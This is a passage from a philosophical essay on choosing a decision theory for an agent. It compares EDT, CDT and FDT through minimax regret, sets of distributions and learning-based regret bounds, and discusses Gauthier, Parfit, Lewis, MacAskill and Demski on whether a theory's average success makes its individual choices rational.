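The developer can do better by tossing a coin to choose between EDT and CDT before she builds the agent. Each agent still has a definite theory for predictors to study, but the largest *expected* regret is only 489.5. A single agent may still lose 979. The toss helps only if whoever selects the problem doesn't know the result. Otherwise, he could send every EDT agent to the mirror problem and every CDT agent to Newcomb's.

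### The weights behind the rule

We can treat the developer's choice as a game against an opponent who picks the weights on the problems and wants the developer's expected regret to be high. The developer can keep it to at most 489.5 by tossing a coin. The opponent can keep it to at least 489.5 by putting half the weight on Newcomb's problem and half on its mirror, because EDT and CDT agents then each lose 979 half the time. The two sides' best guarantees always match in finite games like this one if both players can randomize, according to John von Neumann's minimax theorem.

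The opponent's weights are the least favorable distribution, which maximizes the lowest expected regret the developer can achieve. For someone who believes these weights, tossing a coin is a best choice, and so is choosing either theory outright. The developer therefore acts as if she had chosen this distribution, even though she refused to choose one.

The same thing happens without the mirror problem. If the developer can randomize, she minimizes her largest expected regret by building a CDT agent with probability 1/980. The least favorable distribution then gives Newcomb's problem a weight of 1/980, the threshold found earlier. When each of two theories beats the other on some problem, the least favorable weights always make them tie. Under minimax regret, the developer acts as if the real weights were exactly at the threshold, whereas with evidence about those weights she would learn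 which side of it they are on.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, emphasize that a least favorable distribution depends on the criterion and the available options, and need not match anyone's beliefs. For example, if the mirror problem paid ten times as much, its least favorable weight would fall from 1/2 to 1/11, even though a higher payoff is no reason to think the problem is rarer.

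The connection with weights can fail if the developer cannot randomize. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios in which the option that minimizes the largest regret isn't the best under any assignment of probabilities to the scenarios. In that case the rule doesn't correspond to a hidden distribution, but it also recommends an option that no expected-value maximizer would choose.

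### Three objections

Critics have complained since Savage's time that adding a third option can change how minimax regret ranks the first two. Suppose the followers of a new theory one-box and are so easy to read that the predictor never misjudges them. They also smoke in the medical case, but their deliberation costs them $1,000 on every problem. They average $999,000 in Newcomb's problem, which is $9,000 more than EDT agents, so the regret of every other theory there rises by $9,000.

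| | Newcomb's problem | Medical case | Mirror problem | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 9 | 1 | 979 | 979 |
| CDT | 988 | 0 | 0 | 988 |
| New theory | 0 | 1 | 980 | 980 |

EDT and CDT used to tie, but EDT now ranks first, even though the developer doesn't choose the new theory and adding it didn't change what EDT or CDT earns. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this by submitting a proposal only to change how the planner ranks the others. They also show that pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

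One reply is that the effect is limited because, according to *Maximin Safety* (2015), adding an option that is never strictly the best cannot change the ranking, so an obviously inferior decoy has no influence. The new theory matters because it shows that agents could have earned more in Newcomb's problem, which someone who cares about missed opportunities might reasonably take into account.

Another response is to use maximin instead. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that maximin avoids the problem, but it is still sensitive to irrelevant presents. Anderson and Zachary prove that a continuous rule based on regrets must be equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities if its value never rises when regrets fall and it always ranks two options independently of a third. A developer who wants to keep using regret without letting a third option affect how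 two others rank therefore has to accept probability weights.

A second objection is that the result depends on which problems are included, however rare they are. Adding the mirror problem turned a clear win for EDT into a tie, and CDT would win if the mirror problem's payoff were slightly larger. This would be true even if only one problem in a billion were a mirror problem, whereas under V(T) such a rare problem would have a negligible effect unless its stakes were enormous. Once the mirror problem is in the table, the medical case does not affect any theory's largest regret. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

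Diagonal problems, which are built to defeat a particular theory, can also prevent minimax regret from ranking theories. Suppose the developer leaves out the mirror problem but includes one diagonal problem each for CDT, EDT and FDT, in which that theory's followers earn 1,000 less than everyone else. Every theory then has a maximum regret of 1,000, so they tie. Without a limit on the stakes, regrets can also be arbitrarily large.

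Randomizing helps here too. If the developer rolls a die to pick one of the three theories, the largest expected regret falls to about 333. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, discuss a similar problem in which any agent whose choices its environment can compute has high regret. An agent who faces the problem repeatedly can bring her average regret down to zero if she has a source of randomness that is independent of the rewards, but they are reluctant to make rationality depend on having such a source. A simpler difficulty for the developer is that randomizing doesn't tell her which theory is better, which is what she wanted to know.

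### Using a set of distributions

Someone who can't defend exact weights may still be sure, for instance, that Newcomb's problem is more common than problems built to defeat FDT. Under the gamma-minimax approach, she judges each option by its worst expected payoff, or its largest expected regret, over the set of distributions consistent with what she knows. This is ordinary maximin or minimax regret if the set contains every possible distribution, and ranking by V(T) if it contains only one.

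Suppose the developer believes that 1% of problems are Newcomb's problem, between 0% and 1.5% are mirror problems, and the rest are medical cases. As before, EDT leads CDT by $8,800 per problem if there are no mirror problems, but trails by $5,870 if there are 1.5%. CDT's largest expected regret is therefore $8,800 and EDT's is $5,870, so she picks EDT. With two theories and a single unknown frequency, minimizing the largest expected regret always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, here 0.75%. If the upper limit were above 1.8%, she would pick CDT. She therefore still acts as if she had chosen one distribution, but that distribution now reflects some of what she knows.

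We can also combine the approaches. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) attaches weights to the distributions in the set, so less credible ones count for less. Jansen (2025), in *Contributions to the Decision Theoretic Foundations of Machine Learning and Robust Statistics*, recalls a 1952 proposal by Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann to combine an option's average result under a best guess at the distribution with its worst result. When EDT and CDT tie at 979, even a little trust in the best guess breaks the tie.

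Experiments with artificial agents show the benefits and drawbacks of this kind of caution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests agents that maximize their worst expected reward over a set of hypotheses. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two options. One gave a reward more often, but in "risky" worlds it also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000.

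| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Cautious | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumed 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumed 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Cautious | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who assumed 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent from a badly wrong estimate, but made it perform much worse in mostly safe worlds. The Bayesian agent that had an accurate estimate and always chose whatever looked best so far had a median regret no higher than the cautious agent's in either kind of world. Another Bayesian agent with the same estimate chose partly at random to explore, and its median regret in mostly risky worlds was 28.8.

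The cautious agent also one-boxed in a version of Newcomb's problem with $10 and $1 in the boxes whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. It did so because it compared whole policies and treated the prediction as depending on the policy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no uncertainty to be cautious about, and the result is not evidence that caution favors one-boxing.

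### Collecting data first

The developer might also be able to look at some cases before choosing. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) recommend judging the whole procedure for turning data into a choice by its average result over all the samples it might receive. Manski has long argued for using minimax regret to compare such procedures. He notes that Savage criticized Wald's rule as "ultrapessimistic" and that a procedure with a small maximum regret, by contrast, is close to the best possible in every situation considered.

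Even a little data can greatly reduce the largest expected regret. Suppose every high-stakes case is either Newcomb's problem or its mirror, in unknown proportions. The developer examines one case at random and builds an EDT agent if it is Newcomb's problem and a CDT agent otherwise. Her expected regret is highest when one problem makes up 75% of cases. The wrong theory then does worse by 979 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 489.5 on average, and she picks it a quarter of the time, so her expected regret is about 122. Without data, the lowest maximum she could guarantee was 489.5. If she follows the majority of 101 cases, the maximum falls to about 17. Getting a random sample is difficult, as it is with the logs of AI agents.

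Lim and Park raise a problem for procedures that people choose in advance by minimax regret. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients recover on an old treatment and 99 of 100 recover on a new one. Almost anyone would choose the new treatment, but the minimax-regret rule for trials that assign patients by coin flip recommends the old one. Under every least favorable distribution, the recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, although the observed difference is 44 points. The example is extreme, because coin flips would almost never split the patients so unevenly. But in simulations, Lim and Park found that the rule also conflicts with ordinary significance tests in more realistic trials, particularly when recovery rates are close to 0% or 100%.

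They propose choosing a procedure that will still look reasonable once the data are in. One version, which builds on Manski's work, uses the data to find a plausible range and then minimizes the largest regret within it. Suppose the developer finds 3 cases of Newcomb's problem in a random sample of 3,000 decisions, and the rest resemble the medical case. Her best estimate of the frequency is 0.1%, just below the threshold of 1/980, so CDT would lead by $20 per decision. But a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. Across that range, the largest regret per decision is about $800 if she picks EDT and about $1,850 if she picks CDT, so she picks EDT. Her choice now depends on her data, but also on her use of a 95% interval.

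### Regret bounds for agents that learn

In online learning, an agent learns while it acts, and its regret is its total shortfall compared with the best policy in some class. A "no-regret" algorithm guarantees that the agent's average regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows. This guarantee can hold without assumptions about how likely different situations are, so it may seem that an agent could use such an algorithm to find the right decision theory by trial and error.

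The guarantees offer little protection against rare disasters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that an agent's average regret can approach zero even if it makes any number of serious mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give a "Heaven or Hell" example in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some definitions of regret don't count this failure, because they compare the agent only with what other policies would do in the situations it reaches. Once the agent is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it has no further regret.

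There is a similar gap in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and his co-authors describe a version in which the boxes' contents depend on the agent's probability *p* of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and two-boxing pays *p*/4 more. An agent who always one-boxes gets 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because two-boxing would have paid that much more given the same prediction. An agent who always two-boxes gets only 1/4 but has no regret. Minimizing this kind of regret minimizes the agent's reward. This regret is calculated with the prediction held fixed, as in act-level scoring, while the regrets in the developer's table are calculated by comparing what followers of different theories receive, so she has to decide how to score theories before she can use regret to choose between them.

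Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can learn safely, even when some mistakes are permanent, if it can ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under certain assumptions, including that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, its average regret approaches zero and it needs help less and less often. But this regret is measured against the mentor's results. A mentor who follows CDT would teach the agent to two-box and one who follows EDT would teach it to one-box, so the developer would have to choose a decision theory to choose a mentor.

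Oesterheld and his co-authors don't use regret. Their agents keep testing strategies whose predicted reward is higher than the agent expects to get, and reject those that repeatedly earn less than predicted. Since the agents consider only rewards they actually receive, they learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. This result holds in the limit of an infinite series of decisions, so it guarantees nothing for an agent that faces a high-stakes problem only once.

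## Does average success show that individual choices are rational?

Suppose everyone agrees on how to score decision theories and how to weight the problems, and one theory comes out ahead. Its supporters may want to conclude that people should choose as it recommends, even when this costs them something. They could argue as follows:

1. Agents with theory T do better on average than agents with any rival theory.
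2. So T is the best theory to have.
3. So every choice that T recommends is rational.

Many causal decision theorists could accept lines 1 and 2 but deny that line 3 follows.

One reason for doubt is that a theory can do well on average despite recommending some bad choices. If Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are equally common, and EDT and CDT are the only candidates, EDT agents earn an average of $489,000 more per problem. But this does not show that they are right to abstain from smoking, because abstaining costs them $1,000 and does not help them in Newcomb's problem. Agents who one-boxed and smoked would do better. The argument therefore works only if T is the best of all the theories an agent could have. In that case, a theory that differed from T only by avoiding one costly choice would do no better on average, so that choice must bring some benefit elsewhere.

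Refusing to pay blackmailers can be a choice of this kind. In the earlier example, agents who would refuse lose less on average than agents who would pay, because they seldom receive threats. It is less clear what an agent should do once she has received a threat and knows that she will lose 10 by refusing and only 1 by paying.

### Gauthier's principle

David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition to have. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would benefit the person who made them. Derek Parfit explains in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) that Gauthier assumed people can partly detect one another's intentions. Others will therefore refuse to make useful agreements with anyone who intends to break her promises whenever it suits her. So being trustworthy is better for her, and Gauthier concluded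 that it is rational for her to act on that disposition.

Parfit replies with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One always carries out his threats and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, because that is the only way he can stay free. Then the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the other man to keep the coconut, even though he will die.

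Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his principle. Parfit considers three versions and argues that none of them does what Gauthier needs.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Refuse the coconut and die? | Keep a promise you could secretly break? |
|---|---|---|
| you had good reason to think that acquiring it would make your life go better | yes | yes |
| you still have reason to think that acquiring it made your life go better | yes, if it once saved your life | yes, if being trustworthy has benefited you overall |
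| you have reason to think that having it now is making your life go better | no | no |

The last version avoids the absurd death but no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but often not when they have to carry it out.

Greene describes Gauthier's later view in terms close to the middle version, and says that it works for assurances but not for threats. Someone who promised to repay a rescuer is still better off after paying than if she had never made the promise, but someone who carries out a failed threat is usually no better off than if she had never made it. The same seems true of an agent who has committed to refusing blackmail and receives a demand anyway. She loses 10 by refusing, but would have lost at most 1 without the commitment. On this view she should pay, but blackmailers who can foresee that will threaten her as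 often as they threaten anyone else who pays.

Gauthier also defended his principle with the example of nuclear deterrence. He argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, the acts that the policy requires cannot be irrational. David Lewis disagreed, holding that it could be rational to intend to retaliate and still irrational to do it. Parfit supports Lewis by pointing out that such a policy succeeds because of the intention or disposition, and that the acts are only unwelcome side effects. He imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The robber sees the man take a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and realizes that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does nothing to deter the robber, but on Gauthier's view it is rational because it comes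 from a useful disposition.

The example is convincing because the drugged man could have deterred the robber just as well without burning anything. The disposition is harder to separate from the act when others respond to an accurate prediction of the act. An agent who would reliably change her mind and take both boxes isn't disposed to one-box in the sense that matters to a good predictor. But this shows only that she cannot count on getting the benefit of the disposition without one-boxing. Parfit can reply that one-boxing would still be irrational.

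Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view will do better than people who aim to make each act maximize their own benefit. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the self-interested standard for acts is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If that standard is false, it doesn't matter that believing Gauthier's view is best by that standard. Parfit adds that a belief can be useful without being true. The belief that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie would still be false if a demon rewarded people for holding it.

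### What the notion of rationality is for

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher develops a version of Gauthier's approach meant to avoid the problems in the original. He thinks the usual appeals to intuition give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

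Greene (2013) gives examples of such work in *Rationality and Success*. Once we allow for differences in the accuracy of people's beliefs, we should be able to predict that rational people will tend to do better than irrational ones, and we can often explain why someone ended up worse off by her irrationality. These predictions would fail if people often faced Newcomb's problem and we counted two-boxing as rational. Greene also expects that, given enough time and variety in their circumstances, people will move towards the norms that bring success. He thinks a success-based account can explain this as progress in rationality.

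This is a good reason to have a concept that tracks success. But people also use the concept of rationality to advise someone who has to choose now. If a friend has just received a blackmailer's demand, it doesn't help her to hear that people who refuse seldom receive one. A standard that compares the acts still open to her seems more useful. Fisher's argument therefore establishes line 3 only if either predicting and explaining success matter more than advising people in her position, or a single concept has to serve all of these purposes.

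Greene's view that rationality should not be a handicap faces a similar difficulty. Gauthier had also complained that, on the standard self-interested theory, being rational could be a curse. Parfit replies that any good theory should accept this possibility. Richard Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon that scans people's brains and tortures everyone whose capacity for reasoning exceeds some minimum. People would then be better off being irrational, whichever theory of rationality is correct.

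A commenter on Chappell's post objected that this demon punishes people for how they think, whatever they choose, while the decision theories in question are designed for situations where only choices matter. Greene excludes such cases for much the same reason. His claim is best read as saying that rationality should not be a handicap when others respond only to what people do or would do. The demon is not a counterexample to that claim, but the coconut case may be, because the bomber responds to what his victim would do. In Chappell's version of the coconut case, a man takes a pill that makes him ignore his neighbor's threats. This works until the neighbor threatens him by mistake and blows them both up. Chappell concludes that a disposition can be worth having even when acting on it is foolish.

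### Do the winnings settle it?

In the oldest reply to the one-boxer's taunt, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded that if someone predicts behavior well and richly rewards the irrational choices she predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), agreed, but preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the choice does not cause the reward. Greene objects that the predictor rewards one-boxing, not irrationality as such. This doesn't affect Lewis's version, which requires only that the choice she rewards is in fact irrational.

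Lewis then asked whether one-boxers also have to accept the moral. If they did, their wealth would not show that one-boxing is rational, because everyone would agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich under any theory of rationality. To test this, he imagined a predictor who leaves the million only if she expects the agent to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational.

Suppose the agent is nearly certain that the prediction is right. There are three possibilities:

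- If one-boxing is the irrational choice by EDT's standard, the million is almost certainly there if she one-boxes and not if she two-boxes. But then EDT recommends one-boxing.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the million is almost certainly there only if she two-boxes. But then EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves the million. But then two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so one-boxing is irrational after all.

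Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor could exist. If an agent expects a choice to come with a large enough reward, EDT already counts that choice as rational. A one-boxer can therefore consistently deny that a predictor could openly reward irrationality. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff, since one-boxers can go on thinking that their wealth proves something and two-boxers can go on disagreeing. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also defends the view that the argument from riches leaves the debate over CDT unresolved.

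Causal decision theorists usually add that one-boxers had better options. James Joyce illustrates this by replacing the boxes with a bank account. On Monday, a psychologist stops someone on her way to the bank and offers her $1,000. He tells her that on Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in her account if he predicted that she would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept. Refusing on Monday can't put money in the account. People who refuse are usually richer, but only because they usually already had a million in the bank when he made the offer.

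Someone who gives this reply can still hold that success bears on rationality. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so over many games one-boxers find the million 90% of the time and two-boxers 10% of the time. Chloe looks for a fairer comparison by asking how each choice would do with the same opportunities.

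| | Million present 90% of the time | Million present 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing averages | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Two-boxing averages | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares her own $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe compares the figures within each column, where two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead.

Chloe's proposal would make both choices irrational in a game where a predictor hides $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player not to choose, and is right 80% of the time. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20, but with the same opportunities she would have averaged $80 by picking the white one. The reverse is true for someone who always picks the white door. Chloe revises her proposal and eventually concludes that a rational person creates more wealth in the long run but doesn't necessarily end up with more.

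Gallow's dialogue shows that causal decision theorists can have their own account of how rationality leads to success. But if Chloe is right, V(T) measures something other than that success, because it includes the money that was there before the agent chose. So the argument requires agreement both that T has the highest V(T) and that V(T) measures the kind of success rationality should bring.

Chappell makes a related point in reply to Yudkowsky, who had written that a rational agent should never end up envying someone else's mere choices, and that two-boxers envy the choices of one-boxers. Chappell answers that a two-boxer would really like to have the one-boxer's disposition, then unpredictably change her mind and take both boxes. Few people could do this with a 99% accurate predictor, but wanting something that is almost impossible to get is not a sign of irrationality.

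In the most extreme examples, the agent knows exactly what she will lose by her choice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can prevent her own ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is sure she will never face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, on the grounds that people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this absurd, because she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. But he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

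Refusing does better on average here only if the predictor is far more accurate than in the usual examples. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If he mistakenly threatened 1% of refusers, they would lose $10,000 on average, while payers would lose $1. In general, if refusing costs *k* times as much as paying, it does better on average only if the blackmailer threatens payers more than *k* times as often as refusers. Agents with the best theory will therefore rarely face such a disastrous choice. But when they do, its rarity doesn't reduce their loss or give them a new reason to refuse.

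### One standard for acts and another for procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) offers a compromise by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, from a decision procedure, which an agent uses to choose. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but she would play badly if she thought only about checkmate. She does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

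Moral philosophers use the same distinction. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but they can advise people not to calculate this all the time, because someone who does may seem to be using others as a means to an end, which makes it harder for her to do good. Rule consequentialists go further. On Brad Hooker's version, we judge sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set, so the right act may not have the best consequences. Gauthier's principle has the same structure, with dispositions in place of rules. Defenders of both views must explain why someone should follow a generally useful rule or disposition when she can see that doing otherwise would be better.

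MacAskill prefers global CDT, his name for the view that everything should be judged directly by its own effects. On this view, the right act, disposition, character or decision procedure is whichever one causes the most expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because others can often tell what sort of person someone is. When defecting is the right act, someone who cooperates is acting irrationally from a rational disposition. MacAskill sees no contradiction in this, because the act and the disposition are different things and are judged separately.

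Under the compromise, we can use a ranking by V(T) to choose which decision theory to follow or build into an agent, but not to judge which acts are rational. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would earn the most over an agent's lifetime, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. He adds that the best procedure depends heavily on the world. For example, if people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want his child to adopt anything else. He also thinks the best procedure would look more like a collection of rough rules than like CDT, EDT or FDT, since nobody could constantly carry out the calculations these theories require.

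A defender of one-boxing could reject the compromise without accepting Gauthier's principle. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* takes a similar approach in ethics. It tries to account for the question "What if everybody did that?" by changing the decision theory used to choose among acts, while still evaluating acts rather than rules. Supporters of FDT could likewise say that one-boxing is rational because FDT is the right way to evaluate acts, not because one-boxing comes from a profitable disposition. But they would then need an argument for FDT as a standard for acts, and the high average earnings of its followers would not be enough.

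Demski rejects the compromise because it makes an agent's connected decisions conflict. On MacAskill's view, a woman who might face blackmail should become someone who refuses to pay, but should pay if she is blackmailed. If she always chooses the right act by that view, she will pay, so she won't have the disposition it recommends.

Parfit accepts this consequence. According to the self-interested standard for acts, she should acquire the disposition if she can, because acquiring it is an act with good effects. But once she has it, she will sometimes act irrationally. So she can't always do what the standard recommends, and the best she can do is acquire the disposition and put up with the irrational acts that result.

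This position is consistent, and it suits a designer deciding what kind of agent to build, who can install a disposition without persuading the agent that acting on it is rational. It is more awkward for an agent who governs herself. She can apply both standards to her past choices, but she cannot follow both when one favors paying and the other requires her to be someone who would refuse.

MacAskill and Demski also disagree about Bomb, a case MacAskill uses as an objection to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person alive and will never face another prediction. FDT recommends taking the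 left box. MacAskill thinks this violates the basic principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will give her should take the one that is best for her.

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski replied that a description of a decision problem should always include how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do over the whole process. People who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, and they save $100. Someone choosing a policy beforehand for the best average result would therefore choose the left box unless she valued her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

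MacAskill also objected that it makes no sense to judge choices by the agent's initial probabilities. If someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but now prefers hummus after trying both, surely she should choose hummus. Demski agreed, and pointed out that the best policy by her initial probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. Such policies can use new evidence in most situations. They depart from the usual advice to act on new evidence only in cases like Bomb, where using the evidence would change what the agent was likely to find.

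Demski's reply explains why someone might choose the policy in advance, but MacAskill's agent has already seen the bomb. She has reason to follow the policy only if she still cares about what would have happened in the other cases, and Demski allows that an agent may care only about the real world.

### The comparison with reliabilism

Epistemologists have a similar debate about beliefs. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a method that usually produces true beliefs. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene defends a version of this view for choices, according to which choices are rational when they reliably produce whatever we value, given what the agent believes.

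The comparison makes line 3 look more plausible. A choice can be rational even though it turns out badly, just as a belief can be justified even though it is false. But we normally don't make this allowance if the person knows that her case is an exception. Someone who relies on a good thermometer is justified until she sees that it is broken. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether the million is there, so she has no such warning. In Bomb and in Schwarz's blackmail case, she knows that following her usual method will be disastrous. A defender of Gauthier could reply that her disposition is valuable precisely because it leads her to ignore this knowledge, but then it is no longer much like a reliable way of forming beliefs.

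Reliabilism also has difficulty with changes of environment. A method may be reliable in one environment but not in another, and someone whose experiences all came from a deceiving demon would form false beliefs by methods that work well for us. It seems wrong to call her beliefs unjustified. Greene avoids the practical version of this problem by evaluating choices given the agent's beliefs, so he doesn't count the deception against her choice.

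But a theory's average success also depends on how often each problem occurs. Suppose two women receive identical demands from blackmailers, and each would lose 10 by refusing and 1 by paying. In the first woman's town, blackmailers seldom threaten people who would refuse. In the second woman's town, they threaten half of all people, whether or not those people would refuse. Refusing does better on average in the first town and paying does better in the second, so the argument implies that the same response to the same demand is rational for one woman and irrational for the other. If neither knows how blackmailers in her town behave, this seems as odd as calling the demon's victim unjustified. If we instead used each woman's own beliefs about those frequencies, a finding that T does best on average would support line 3 only for people who were aware of it.

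The other difficulty is that any belief comes from many methods at once. A man who identifies a distant bird at dusk has used his eyesight, his eyesight in poor light, and his eyesight on distant birds in poor light. These methods may differ greatly in reliability, and reliabilists have to say which one counts.

A choice can likewise come from many dispositions. Suppose someone faces Newcomb's problem a hundred times. The predictor is 99% accurate in 99 cases, but in the other she predicts by tossing a coin, and the agent knows this. One-boxing in that case is part of a general disposition to one-box, which earns $969,200 more per problem than always two-boxing. It is also part of a narrower disposition to one-box when the prediction is random, which earns $1,000 less than two-boxing. If we judge the choice by how well its disposition does, our verdict depends on which disposition we consider.

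Parfit's castaway example has the same problem. The castaway might ignore all threats, ignore threats unless doing so would be disastrous, or ignore them only until help arrives. Parfit has to stipulate that no qualified disposition would have protected the castaway as well. He also notes that if Gauthier allowed such exceptions for threats, Gauthier would have to allow them for promises too, which would undermine his case for always keeping promises.

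A natural solution is to use the narrowest disposition that other people can tell apart from similar ones. If predictors can tell whether an agent one-boxes only when the prediction isn't random, she loses nothing by making that exception, and has no reason to one-box when the prediction is random. If they can't tell, she loses nothing either way. But a blackmailer may be able to recognize people who never pay but not people who pay only to avoid ruin, and then she could lose the protection she wanted by making an exception. Which choices belong together would then depend on what the people around her can detect, so the same choice could belong to a successful disposition in one town and an unsuccessful one in another.
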